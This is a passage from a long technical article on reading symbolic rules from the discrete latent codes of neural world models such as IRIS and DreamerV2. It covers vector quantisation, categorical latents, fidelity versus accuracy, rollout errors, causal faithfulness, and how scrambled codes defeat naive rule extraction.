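# Reading symbolic rules from the discrete latent codes of neural world models, and testing whether the rules are faithful

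## World models, discrete codes and the forms a rule can take

A world model is a neural network, or several trained together, that predicts how an environment changes, usually given an agent's actions. The environment may be a video game, a robot's workbench or a road. Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early version, a module that learned to predict a controller's future inputs from its past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside a learned simulation of this kind, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues recount in their survey *World Models* (2026).

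Some world models represent the state of the environment with discrete codes, which are values from a finite set. Because these codes look like symbols, researchers have tried to name the object each one stands for and to write the network's predictions as readable rules, such as "if code A is present and the agent presses left, code B comes next." The main difficulty is that such a rule can fit every recorded observation and still misdescribe the network.

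### From image to prediction and back

*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) defines a world model by its internal state, which must summarise more of the world than the current observation shows, change over time in a way that constrains what comes next, and reflect the consequences of the agent's actions. A network that only labels or compresses images therefore does not qualify as a world model.

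Most world models have three parts. An encoder turns the current observation $x_t$, usually an image, into a latent state $z_t$, a compact internal description. A transition model takes the latent states and actions so far and gives a probability distribution over the next latent state, $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$. A decoder turns a latent state back into an image. After training, the model can run without the environment by feeding each predicted state back into the transition model as input. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and an early error carries into every later step.

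A rule about the model's predictions describes the transition model. The way the encoder produces discrete codes determines the vocabulary available to the rule.

### Vector quantisation

One common method comes from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu's *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). They built an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and put a codebook in the middle: a learned list of $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a vector $z_e(x)$ of the same length as the codebook vectors. The network then looks up the nearest entry,

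$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert_2, \qquad z_q(x) = e_k,$$

and passes $e_k$ to the decoder in place of the encoder's own output.

Suppose a codebook contains three vectors, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An encoder output of (0.9, 0.2) lies 0.22 from the second entry, 0.92 from the first and 1.20 from the third, so the network picks code 2 and the decoder receives (1, 0). An output of (1.1, −0.1) is also assigned code 2, so the decoder cannot distinguish the two outputs. The integer 2 contains all the information it receives about either one. The encoder usually produces many output vectors for an image, one for each code position. With 32 by 32 code positions and 512 codebook entries, van den Oord and colleagues compressed colour images of 128 by 128 pixels to about one forty-third of their size in bits, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

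The lookup makes training awkward. Gradient descent relies on how a small change in the encoder's output would change the error, but a small change nearly always leaves the chosen code as it was. The straight-through estimator gets around this by copying the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output on the backward pass, as though the lookup were not there. In the example, if moving the decoder's input towards (0, 1) would reduce the error, the copied gradient moves the encoder's output in the same direction, and after enough updates the output crosses into the region for code 3. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradient estimates as biased but effective.

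Because the copied gradient bypasses the codebook, the codebook needs a loss term of its own. Written as a quantity to minimise, the whole loss is

$$L = -\log p(x \mid z_q(x)) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where sg, for "stop gradient", leaves a value unchanged and blocks any gradient through it. The first term measures reconstruction error. The next pulls the chosen codebook vector towards the encoder's output, and the last keeps the encoder's output close to the vector it selected. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference.

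No term in this loss refers to objects. Each codebook vector is meant "to summarize a cluster of encoder outputs" (*Generative Models*, 2026), and a cluster may equally correspond to a ball, a shade of background, or a ball together with half a paddle.

### Categorical latents

A categorical latent gives a discrete code without a codebook lookup. The encoder outputs one score $\ell_i$ for each of $n$ classes, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

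$$\pi_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\ell_j)} .$$

The network samples one class from these probabilities and encodes it as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the chosen position and 0 everywhere else. Sampling blocks the gradient, much as the nearest-vector lookup does.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, got round the block in two moves. They began with an exact way to sample, the Gumbel-Max trick: for each class, draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute the noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and choose the class with the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$. All the randomness now sits in the noise, which needs no gradient. They then replaced the hard choice of the largest value with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

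$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)} .$$

Suppose the noisy scores of three classes are 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the weights $y$ are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. At 0.1, they are 0.993, 0.007 and practically zero. As the temperature falls towards zero, the vector becomes one-hot but the gradients become more erratic, so Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training.

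The temperature matters for reading the codes because a vector such as (0.57, 0.35, 0.08) holds real-valued information that a decoder can use. Van den Oord and colleagues tried a comparable relaxation of vector quantisation but could not train with it from scratch, because the decoder always learned to invert the relaxation and no quantisation took place. Jang and colleagues also described a straight-through variant, which makes the hard choice on the forward pass and uses the gradient of $y$ only on the backward pass, so its codes are discrete throughout training. On images of handwritten digits it scored somewhat worse than the relaxed version, with a loss of 107.8 against 101.5, although both used hard one-hot codes at evaluation.

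### Two Atari models, and the field since

IRIS, from Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret's *Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), uses vector quantisation. In its Atari form the encoder turns each frame of the game into a 4 by 4 grid of codes from a codebook of 512 entries. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, receives the codes and actions so far as one long sequence. It then predicts the next frame's codes one at a time, each in the light of those it has already predicted for that frame:

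$$\hat z_{t+1}^{\,k} \sim p(\hat z_{t+1}^{\,k} \mid z_{\le t},\, a_{\le t},\, z_{t+1}^{<k}) .$$

The transformer also predicts the reward and whether the game ends. With the equivalent of two hours of play per game, an agent trained only inside this model beat human players on 10 of 26 Atari games. After training on 120 games of *Pong*, the model reproduced the ball's path pixel for pixel from two real frames and the true sequence of actions.

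Micheli and colleagues wrote that the autoencoder learns "a symbolic language of its own", but their main evidence consists of game scores and decoded images, which do not show what any single code stands for. The encoder handles one frame at a time, and a single frame shows a ball's position but not its direction. The transformer has to infer the direction from earlier frames, so a rule that maps the codes of one frame to the codes of the next would leave out information the prediction depends on.

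DreamerV2 is two years older and uses categorical latents. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, gave it 32 of them with 32 classes each. Laid end to end, the one-hot vectors form a string of 1,024 places of which exactly 32 hold a 1. The authors did not use Gumbel-Softmax. Their network draws a hard sample, adds the class probabilities, and subtracts the same probabilities with the gradient blocked. The two additions cancel, so the value stays one-hot while the gradient is that of the probabilities. The core of the model is four equations:

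$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \quad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \quad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \quad \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

Here the encoder $q$ produces the codes using the image, $\hat z_t$ is the model's prediction of the codes without the image, and $h_t$ is a continuous recurrent state that the model uses alongside the codes. One loss term pulls the prediction towards the encoder's codes and, with a quarter of the weight, the codes towards the prediction. The codes therefore depend partly on what is easy for the model to predict.

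When Hafner and colleagues swapped the categorical latents for continuous Gaussian ones, the categorical version did better on 42 of 55 games, worse on 8 and about the same on 5. They did not know why, but one of their guesses was that discrete codes suit abrupt events, such as entering a new room or an item vanishing. The comparison is of game scores, so it gives no particular reason to think the codes are easy to read.

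Both systems are now part of the field's history. Zidan and colleagues list discrete tokens as one of six kinds of representation in current use, along with raw pixels, continuous latents, joint embeddings, object-centric states and three-dimensional maps. They single out large systems including DeepMind's Genie, NVIDIA's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2. Kim dates representative discrete-token models, including IRIS and the driving model GAIA-1, to 2022–2025, and models that predict continuous embeddings, such as V-JEPA 2, to 2023–2026. Kim's table suggests that a method that can read only discrete codes will apply to only part of the field, though a table of examples is weak evidence that discrete-token models are in decline.

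### Codes, grounding and rules

Discussions of "symbolic" world models often conflate three achievements. The first is having discrete codes, which a model trained with a codebook or hard categorical sampling has by construction. The second is grounding, which means establishing which object, property or relation a code stands for, and requires evidence about how the code behaves. The third is writing rules that state which codes follow from which under an action.

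Any of these can succeed while another fails. Without knowing what either code represents, someone could tabulate that code 17 gives way to code 203 whenever the agent presses left. Or they could find that code 17 appears whenever a ball is in the top left corner, but not know what the transition model does with it. The codes can also leave out something important. DreamerV2 fell behind on *Video Pinball*, and Hafner and colleagues suspected that its training did little to make the model represent the ball, which occupies a single pixel. If they are right, no rule over those codes could refer to the ball.

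Writing a rule in symbols does not establish what the symbols refer to. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on an AI alignment forum, argues this using a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects the rain and the sprinkler, both of these wet the pavement, and the wet pavement is slippery. The diagram is readable because of its five labels. Replacing them with random strings leaves the mathematics unchanged, but nobody can then say what the diagram is about, and the same structure might describe somebody's sleep. On this view, checking that a node labelled "tree" tracks trees is the same problem as checking what a neuron tracks.

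One reply to the post accepts the point but objects to the title. It argues that if a logical model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the logical model is plainly easier to understand because there is less to label. That seems right, and it gives rules over codes a modest advantage, since they leave less to ground, although the grounding still has to be done. In practice, the codes of trained models have been hard to name.

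### A ball on four cells

A toy world illustrates the forms a rule can take. A ball moves along a strip of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. At each time step, it moves one cell in the direction it is heading. If no cell lies ahead, it reverses and moves one cell back. An arrow on the ball shows its heading, so a single image is enough to determine the whole state.

Suppose a network has learned this world and represents it with two code positions, one for the cell and one for the direction, R or L. A real network would use arbitrary integers, and somebody would have to work out that, for example, 17 means cell 3. There is no agent, so the tick is the only action.

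A transition table lists the next state for every combination of state and action:

| State now | State after one tick |
|---|---|
| 1, R | 2, R |
| 2, R | 3, R |
| 3, R | 4, R |
| 4, R | 3, L |
| 4, L | 3, L |
| 3, L | 2, L |
| 2, L | 1, L |
| 1, L | 2, R |

Six of the eight states form a loop. The other two, (1, R) and (4, L), lead into the loop, but no state leads to them, so they occur only if somebody starts the ball there. Footage of a ball already in motion would contain no evidence about those two rows, however long it ran, and a network trained on it might predict anything for them.

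Tables can use the raw integer codes without grounding, but they quickly become too large to be practical. A single IRIS frame has $512^{16}$ possible grids of codes, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, and the DreamerV2 codes allow $32^{32}$ combinations, about $10^{48}$. Any readable rule set for such a model must leave out or merge almost all of these combinations.

A finite-state machine consists of a finite set of states, a set of inputs, and a function that gives the next state for each state and input. It usually also has a start state and an output for each state. The table above defines a machine with eight states, but fewer are enough if the output is only the cell, with the arrow hidden. In that case (4, R) and (4, L) are interchangeable, because both show cell 4 and both lead to (3, L). The two states at cell 1 are interchangeable for the same reason. Merging each pair leaves a ring of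 six states with the outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. This smaller machine predicts the visible cell perfectly, although the network has eight states.

A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of tests, each on one variable. The first test here is whether the ball is in cell 4. If it is, the next state is (3, L). If not, the second test is whether the ball is in cell 1, and if it is, the next state is (2, R). Otherwise, the third test is whether the direction is R. The ball moves one cell right if it is and one cell left if it isn't, keeping its heading in both cases. These three tests lead to four endings, or leaves, which cover all eight states. If each leaf may hold only a fixed state, and not an instruction such as "one cell right", the tree needs six leaves. Another tree could test the direction first and the end cells afterwards and make identical predictions, so the order of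 the tests is no evidence about the order in which the network computes anything.

STRIPS operators take their name from a planning program of the early 1970s. The state becomes a list of facts, such as *at(2)* and *heading(R)*, and an operator describes an action by the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Every fact outside those lists stays as it was. Four operators describe the ball:

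| Operator | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right, for x = 1, 2 or 3 | at(x), heading(R) | at(x+1) | at(x) |
| Bounce at the right end | at(4), heading(R) | at(3), heading(L) | at(4), heading(R) |
| Move left, for x = 2, 3 or 4 | at(x), heading(L) | at(x−1) | at(x) |
| Bounce at the left end | at(1), heading(L) | at(2), heading(R) | at(1), heading(L) |

Exactly one operator applies in each state. With an agent in the world, several might apply at once, and a planning program could search for a sequence of them that reaches a goal. A strip of 400 cells would need only the same four operators with new limits, while a table would need 800 rows. However, the operators require grounding, because *at(3)* describes the ball's position, and no one can write it without knowing which code means cell 3.

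Researchers also write rules as ordinary computer programs. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) defines symbolic world modelling as representing an environment's transition dynamics as an executable program. A program fitted only to the environment can model the ball well without describing how a neural network predicts it.

### Why people want such rules

Reading rules out of a neural world model is appealing partly for practical reasons. According to *PoE-World* (2025), which aims to improve on earlier models written as programs, neural world models are flexible but need enormous amounts of training data, while the earlier programs learn from less data but have struggled to scale beyond simple grid worlds. Extracting rules from a network that has already learned its environment might combine the network's flexibility with the legibility of a program. A person can check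 a rule by reading it, and a planner can use it directly.

A more ambitious motive comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a forum post from early 2023 or before, argues that tools for reading and editing an advanced AI's world model would be enough for alignment, even if the AI's plans and goals stayed opaque. People could see what the AI knows and define its goal by pointing to a concept inside the model, instead of using a measurable stand-in as they do today. The post argues that such tools are feasible because many parts of the AI would need to look up the same concepts. The concepts should therefore share a format, and anyone who worked out that format could read the whole model at once.

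The post itself reports contrary evidence. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but did not mention the tower when prompted about Rome. It should have done so if it kept its facts about Rome in one place. One commenter added that a world model may contain several concepts that roughly match a human one, and that training determines which of them exist.

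In *Research Agenda* (2025), the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposed building a process that outputs a world model in a symbolic language. Reading the result would be hard in a familiar way, like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together. Ruthenis accepts that symbol manipulation has failed as a way of learning and does not propose to use it, but claims that the end product can be symbolic however it is produced. The main support for this claim is that people already have world models they can read. They understand a body through its organs and an economy through its firms, in steps small enough for working memory.

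A commenter called the premise plainly false in most domains. People ride bicycles and touch-type without being able to state the rules they follow. If they could read those rules off, the same tasks would be much easier with the other hand. Everyone with ordinary sight has a rich visual model of the world, yet drawing takes years to learn. Native speakers notice grammatical errors at once but still have to study grammar at school.

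Ruthenis replied that every concept a person can call to mind, such as "cat", "tree" or "grammar", is a readable variable in that person's world model, and that together these concepts include all of science and technology. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that science looks explainable because it accumulates only through steps that people can explain to each other. Researchers often can't explain the individual steps they take, such as how they sense which problem to try. The commenter also guessed, with great uncertainty, that a readable world model taken from a "GPT-10" might be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

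A separate objection rests on a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is far too complex to hold in mind but is still usable, because readers fetch one article at a time. That seems an adequate reply to the worry about size, but it doesn't address the bicycle example, where the problem is that nobody has managed to write down how to ride one. If some of a trained network's knowledge is like that, a set of rules could be right about everything it covers and still omit much of what makes the network good at prediction.

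## Theory: what it means for a rule to be faithful, and what discreteness cannot guarantee

A rule can match the environment without matching the network when the network makes mistakes. In the earlier example of the ball on four cells, suppose a network has learned seven of the eight transitions correctly but gets (4, R) wrong, where the ball is at the right-hand wall and heading into it. The real ball bounces to (3, L), but the network predicts that it stays at (4, R). Since the next prediction starts from there, the predicted ball never leaves the wall.

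### Accuracy, fidelity and coverage

Let $E(s,a)$ be the state that follows state $s$ under action $a$ in the environment, $N(s,a)$ the network's prediction and $R(s,a)$ the rule set's prediction. A rule set may be silent about some situations, so let $D$ be the situations it covers. Each situation has a weight $w(s,a)$, and the weights add up to 1. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{(s,a)\in D} w(s,a),$$

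$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{D} w(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[R(s,a)=E(s,a)]}{\text{coverage}}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{\sum_{D} w(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[R(s,a)=N(s,a)]}{\text{coverage}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a network that outputs probabilities, $N(s,a)$ can be the most probable next state.

With equal weight on the eight states, three rule sets for the ball score as follows:

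| Rule set | Coverage | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook rules | 8/8 | 8/8 | 7/8 |
| Textbook rules, except that the ball sticks at (4, R) | 8/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| The two "move" rules, with no bounces | 6/8 | 6/6 | 6/6 |

The rule set in the last row scores perfectly on both measures only because it makes no prediction in the cases the network gets wrong, so a fidelity score means little without the rule set's coverage.

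A rule set's accuracy and fidelity differ by at most the network's error rate on the states the rules cover, because wherever the network is right, a rule matches both the network and the environment or neither. A perfectly accurate rule set with full coverage therefore has fidelity equal to the network's accuracy. Someone could copy a game's rules from its manual, compare them with a well-trained network and report high fidelity without having extracted anything from the network.

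### Which states count

A recorded test set weights states by how often they occur, rather than equally as in the toy example. A ball in motion circles through six states and is at (4, R) on one tick in six, which gives the textbook rules a fidelity of 5/6. On a strip of 400 cells, the loop has 798 states, only one of which has the ball at the right-hand wall and heading into it, so the fidelity rises to 797/798, or 99.87%. A random sample of 500 transitions would contain no disagreement about 53% of the time, even though every ball that this network simulates for long enough ends up stuck.

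The weights could also come from the network's own rollouts. On the four-cell strip, a rollout from (2, R) goes to (3, R), then to (4, R), and stays there. Over 100 steps, the textbook rules agree with the network on only the first two steps, so their fidelity is 2%. The fidelity of the same rules to the same network is therefore 87.5%, 83% or 2%, depending on the weights.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) relates the weakness of next-step tests to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about finite-state machines. In a machine with no redundant states, any two states differ in at least one continuation, which is possible from one state and impossible from the other. But the two states may share many continuations, and the shortest one that separates them may be long. A model that confuses the states makes no visible error until a test gets that far. On the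 strip of 400 cells, when a ball is at cell 200 and heading right, the model makes 200 correct predictions before the fault appears.

### From one step to a rollout

Suppose a rule matches the network with probability $f$ at each step, and the errors are independent. The chance that the rule and the network agree throughout a $k$-step rollout is $f^k$. For $k = 100$, this is about 37% when $f = 0.99$ and about 90% when $f = 0.999$.

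The ball example shows that the independence assumption can badly overestimate or underestimate how long rollouts agree. With the fault at (4, R), one-step fidelity over the eight states is 7/8, so independence predicts that 39% of rollouts agree for seven steps. None do, because every path reaches (4, R) within six ticks. If the fault is instead at (4, L), which no other state leads to, one-step fidelity is still 7/8, but rollouts from the other seven states agree forever. Independence predicts that fewer than two in a million rollouts agree for 100 steps.

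Studies of language models have found that errors cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct reasoning step and 8.9% after a wrong one. It also points out that, for a given average error rate, positive dependence between errors raises the chance of a run with no errors, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size did not fix this, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not have the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the power formula as only a baseline, partly because a run can recover after an error. The sticking network does not recover, although it agrees with the textbook rules again on one tick in six, whenever the textbook ball returns to (4,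 R).

For latent states that are continuous vectors, *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a standard bound. If each prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$, and the learned transition function multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$, then the error after $K$ steps is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1}).$$

At $L = 0.9$ the error bound never exceeds $10\epsilon$. At $L = 1$ it reaches $100\epsilon$ after 100 steps, and at $L = 1.1$ about $138{,}000\epsilon$. These are upper limits, and actual errors can behave quite differently across tasks. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found that errors grew exponentially in one world model, MoSim, but fell over time on a task with a spinning object, probably because the object comes to rest. Discrete codes make error growth less smooth, since the codebook lookup may remove a small error entirely or turn it into a different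 code.

One-step scores can also rank models wrongly. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better over short distances, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions when the goals were distant.

### Strong agents with weak world models

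In practice, the rules of a network trained on a game can differ greatly from the game's own rules, even when the agent plays well. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn with a world model, including DreamerV3, a successor of DreamerV2, and Simulus, whose world model predicts discrete tokens. These agents cycle through playing the real game, updating the world model on the new data and practising inside the model.

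Lu and colleagues froze each finished world model, then trained a new policy (the part of the agent that chooses actions) from scratch entirely inside it, using the agent's own learning method. Both policies then played 20 episodes of real *Pong*, in which scores range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
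| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

They also connected each frozen model to an outside controller trained on the real game and looked at the frames the model generated. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's rollout, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. Simulus reversed the ball in mid-flight, TWISTER produced impossible contacts between ball and paddle, and STORM failed to respond properly to actions. The rollouts had looked consistent under the agents' original policies, presumably because those policies kept to states that were common in their models' training data. If so, this is an example of the weighting problem in a real system. "The ball rebounds from the paddle" is an accurate rule of *Pong*, but these networks do not always predict it.

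The gap seen in *Pong* also appeared in most of the other games. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. DIAMOND was not tested because it required too much compute. The study's main weakness is that it used one training seed per agent. The scores also depend on the learning method, and a policy might fail by exploiting a few faults in an otherwise good model. The scores are therefore evidence that the models are unreliable simulators, but they do not measure how many individual predictions are wrong.

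Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model may only need to generate useful variations on the agent's current play while fresh data keep correcting it. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER showed a weaker effect, but Simulus did not get worse and STORM showed no steady trend. Their explanation is probably partly right, but the models may also learn too little about the ball. Adding a training loss for errors in the ball's region raised the scores of policies trained on the models' images by 5.8 to 12.0 points in four of the five architectures, though the best average was still only −1.0.

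A theorem from the previous year seems to point the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. If the agent's chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, then its choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ in the environment, with

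$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error on a transition with probability 0.5 is at most 0.075. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent need not have learned that the transition exists. The theorem is consistent with the *Pong* results because it concerns information in the choices of an agent with many goals, whereas the *Pong* agents have one, and because it does not constrain a separate network trained alongside the policy. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing useful about the transitions can be inferred from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for the next step.

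### Matching the mechanism

A rule set can have perfect fidelity and still reach its predictions in a different way from the network. For rules extracted from collections of decision trees, *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement between predictions, from internal fidelity, which is agreement between decision processes. Internal fidelity is commonly estimated by ranking the input features by their importance to each model and correlating the two rankings. This check is weak because the ball has only two features, cell and direction, so two completely different procedures have an even chance of ranking them alike.

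Bonasera and Carrizosa also separate two purposes of rule extraction. People who want to understand a model's predictions should judge the rules by fidelity, and people who want a readable replacement for the model should judge them by accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that high fidelity does not guarantee accuracy. Eshbaugh trained neural networks on ordinary prediction tasks, fitted a linear surrogate model to each network's outputs, and measured fit by $R^2$, the share of variance that a model accounts for. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.92 against the network's outputs but 0.67 against the real costs. Against the real costs, the network had 0.87 and a linear model fitted directly to the data had 0.78.

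It is not very surprising that the surrogate did worse than the other linear model, since a least-squares fit is by definition the best linear predictor of the data it was fitted to. The comparison with the network is more worrying, because the network's advantage over a linear model lay in the 8% of its behaviour that the surrogate missed. Rules for a world model could fail in the same way, by reproducing the static background perfectly and leaving out the ball.

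In Eshbaugh's housing study, the network and surrogate learned from middle-income districts. The surrogate's fit to the network was about 0.65 both there and in the highest-income districts, but the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income districts and more accurately in the highest-income ones. Fidelity stayed the same while the network became less reliable, which is one example of the problems simplified models have with unfamiliar inputs.

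*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer, on inputs from a stated distribution. IRIS, for example, predicts a frame's codes one at a time, so a rule set that computes them all at once could reproduce every frame and still fail this stricter standard.

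The standard assumes that the network contains a definite explanation for the rules to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for this assumption, but it is open to doubt. They also accept that explanations depend on the interpreter, whose purpose affects what counts as a close match and whose concepts limit what the explanation can contain. For example, an explanation that is good enough for roughly steering a network may be useless for guaranteeing its safety.

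Causal faithfulness makes part of this testable. The tester edits a state inside the network, makes the corresponding change to the rule's variables, and compares the results. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the score as an average over inputs and edits. Adapted to rules, it is

$$\text{causal faithfulness} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\; i \sim \Pi}\big[\, d\big(N(s, \omega(i)),\, R(s, i)\big)\big].$$

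Here $i$ is a change to the rule's variables, such as "set the direction to L", and $\omega(i)$ is the matching edit inside the network. The tester draws inputs from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and changes from the distribution $\Pi$, and $d$ is 0 if the two results match and 1 otherwise. A common edit, the interchange intervention, copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the success rate of these interventions to measure how closely a simple causal model describes a network.

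Suppose a second network predicts all eight transitions of the ball correctly. It has a direction code, but it also keeps the heading in a continuous vector, and its transition function reads only the vector. The textbook rules have a fidelity of 8/8. If we flip the direction code at (2, R) and leave the vector unchanged, the rules predict that the ball will move to (1, L), but the network still predicts (3, R). The rules and the network also disagree after the flip at (2, L) and at both states in cell 3. They still agree in cells 1 and 4, where both headings lead to the same next state. Causal faithfulness under this edit is therefore 4/8.

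If the tester instead copies the direction code from a state chosen at random, half the copies change nothing and the score rises to 6/8. Both scores are correct, but as Asiaee stresses, scores under different distributions of edits support different claims, so a report should state the distribution. It should also give the number of tests. By a general bound that Asiaee uses, 738 random tests are enough to estimate such a score to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 18,445 are enough to estimate it to within 1 point. These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of tests in advance rather than stopping when the score looks good.

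### The same predictions in scrambled codes

All of these comparisons need a translation between the network's codes and the rule's vocabulary. So far the ball has had one code for its cell and one for its direction, but nothing about discreteness makes a network divide the information that way. A network could just as well use a first code with the values a, b, c and d, and a second with the values p and q, as follows:

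| Ball | Codes now | Codes after one tick |
|---|---|---|
| 1, R | a, p | b, p |
| 2, R | b, p | c, q |
| 3, R | c, q | d, q |
| 4, R | d, q | d, p |
| 4, L | c, p | d, p |
| 3, L | d, p | a, q |
| 2, L | a, q | b, q |
| 1, L | b, q | b, p |

Every prediction is still correct. If $T$ is the original transition function and $\varphi$ the recoding, the new function is $T' = \varphi \circ T \circ \varphi^{-1}$. Applying it $k$ times gives $\varphi \circ T^k \circ \varphi^{-1}$, so rollouts of any length also stay correct, and a decoder that first applies $\varphi^{-1}$ produces the same images.

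However, rules that treat each code as a property of the ball can no longer describe a bounce, because no code means "heading right" or "at the wall". Neither code alone gives any information about the ball's direction. The first narrows the ball's cell to two possibilities, and the second gives no information about the cell.

Other rules have replaced them. Whenever the first code is a, it changes to b and the second code stays the same. The same goes for c and d. These rules are short and have perfect fidelity, but a stands for either a ball in cell 1 moving right or a ball in cell 2 moving left, a property no one would think to name. A researcher who found such a regularity in a trained network might spend a long time looking for the object that explains it.

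There are 40,320 ways to assign the eight pairs of codes to the eight states, and only 48 of them, or one in 840, keep the cell in the first code and the direction in the second. Training does not choose among these assignments at random, but low error alone gives no reason to expect one of the 48.

A tester who knows $\varphi$ can undo the scrambling by translating "reverse the ball" into the right edit to both codes, which makes the textbook rules causally faithful again. But if any translation is allowed, passing the test is no longer evidence that the rules are faithful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted translations can make any neural network match any algorithm perfectly. They also trained flexible translations for language models with random, untrained weights, on the task of identifying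 a sentence's indirect object. Interchange interventions succeeded 100% of the time although the models had learned nothing, so the success effectively came from the translations.

Restricting the translation, for instance to linear functions, removes the problem, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. For discrete codes, a natural restriction is that each variable in a rule must come from a single code position. The textbook rules then fail on the scrambled network, which seems right if the goal is to read the codes directly. Even with restrictions, the answer may not be unique. In experiments, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention, and single algorithms that matched different parts of one network.

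### When a network recovers the true variables

Trained networks may tend to avoid scrambled codes, even though such codes are possible. Zhang, Chen and Chen (ICML 2025) proved a result of this kind in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* They assume that hidden variables $z_1, \dots, z_d$, each −1 or 1, generate the data through an invertible function, and that every combination of values can occur. The network must solve many tasks, each a function of the hidden variables.

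Zhang and colleagues measure a function's complexity by its degree. Any function of such variables can be written as a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of variables in the product with the most variables. For example, the larger of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 - \tfrac12 z_1 z_2$, which has degree 2. They consider an idealised learner that solves every task exactly, using a shared representation and task-specific functions whose total degree is as low as possible.

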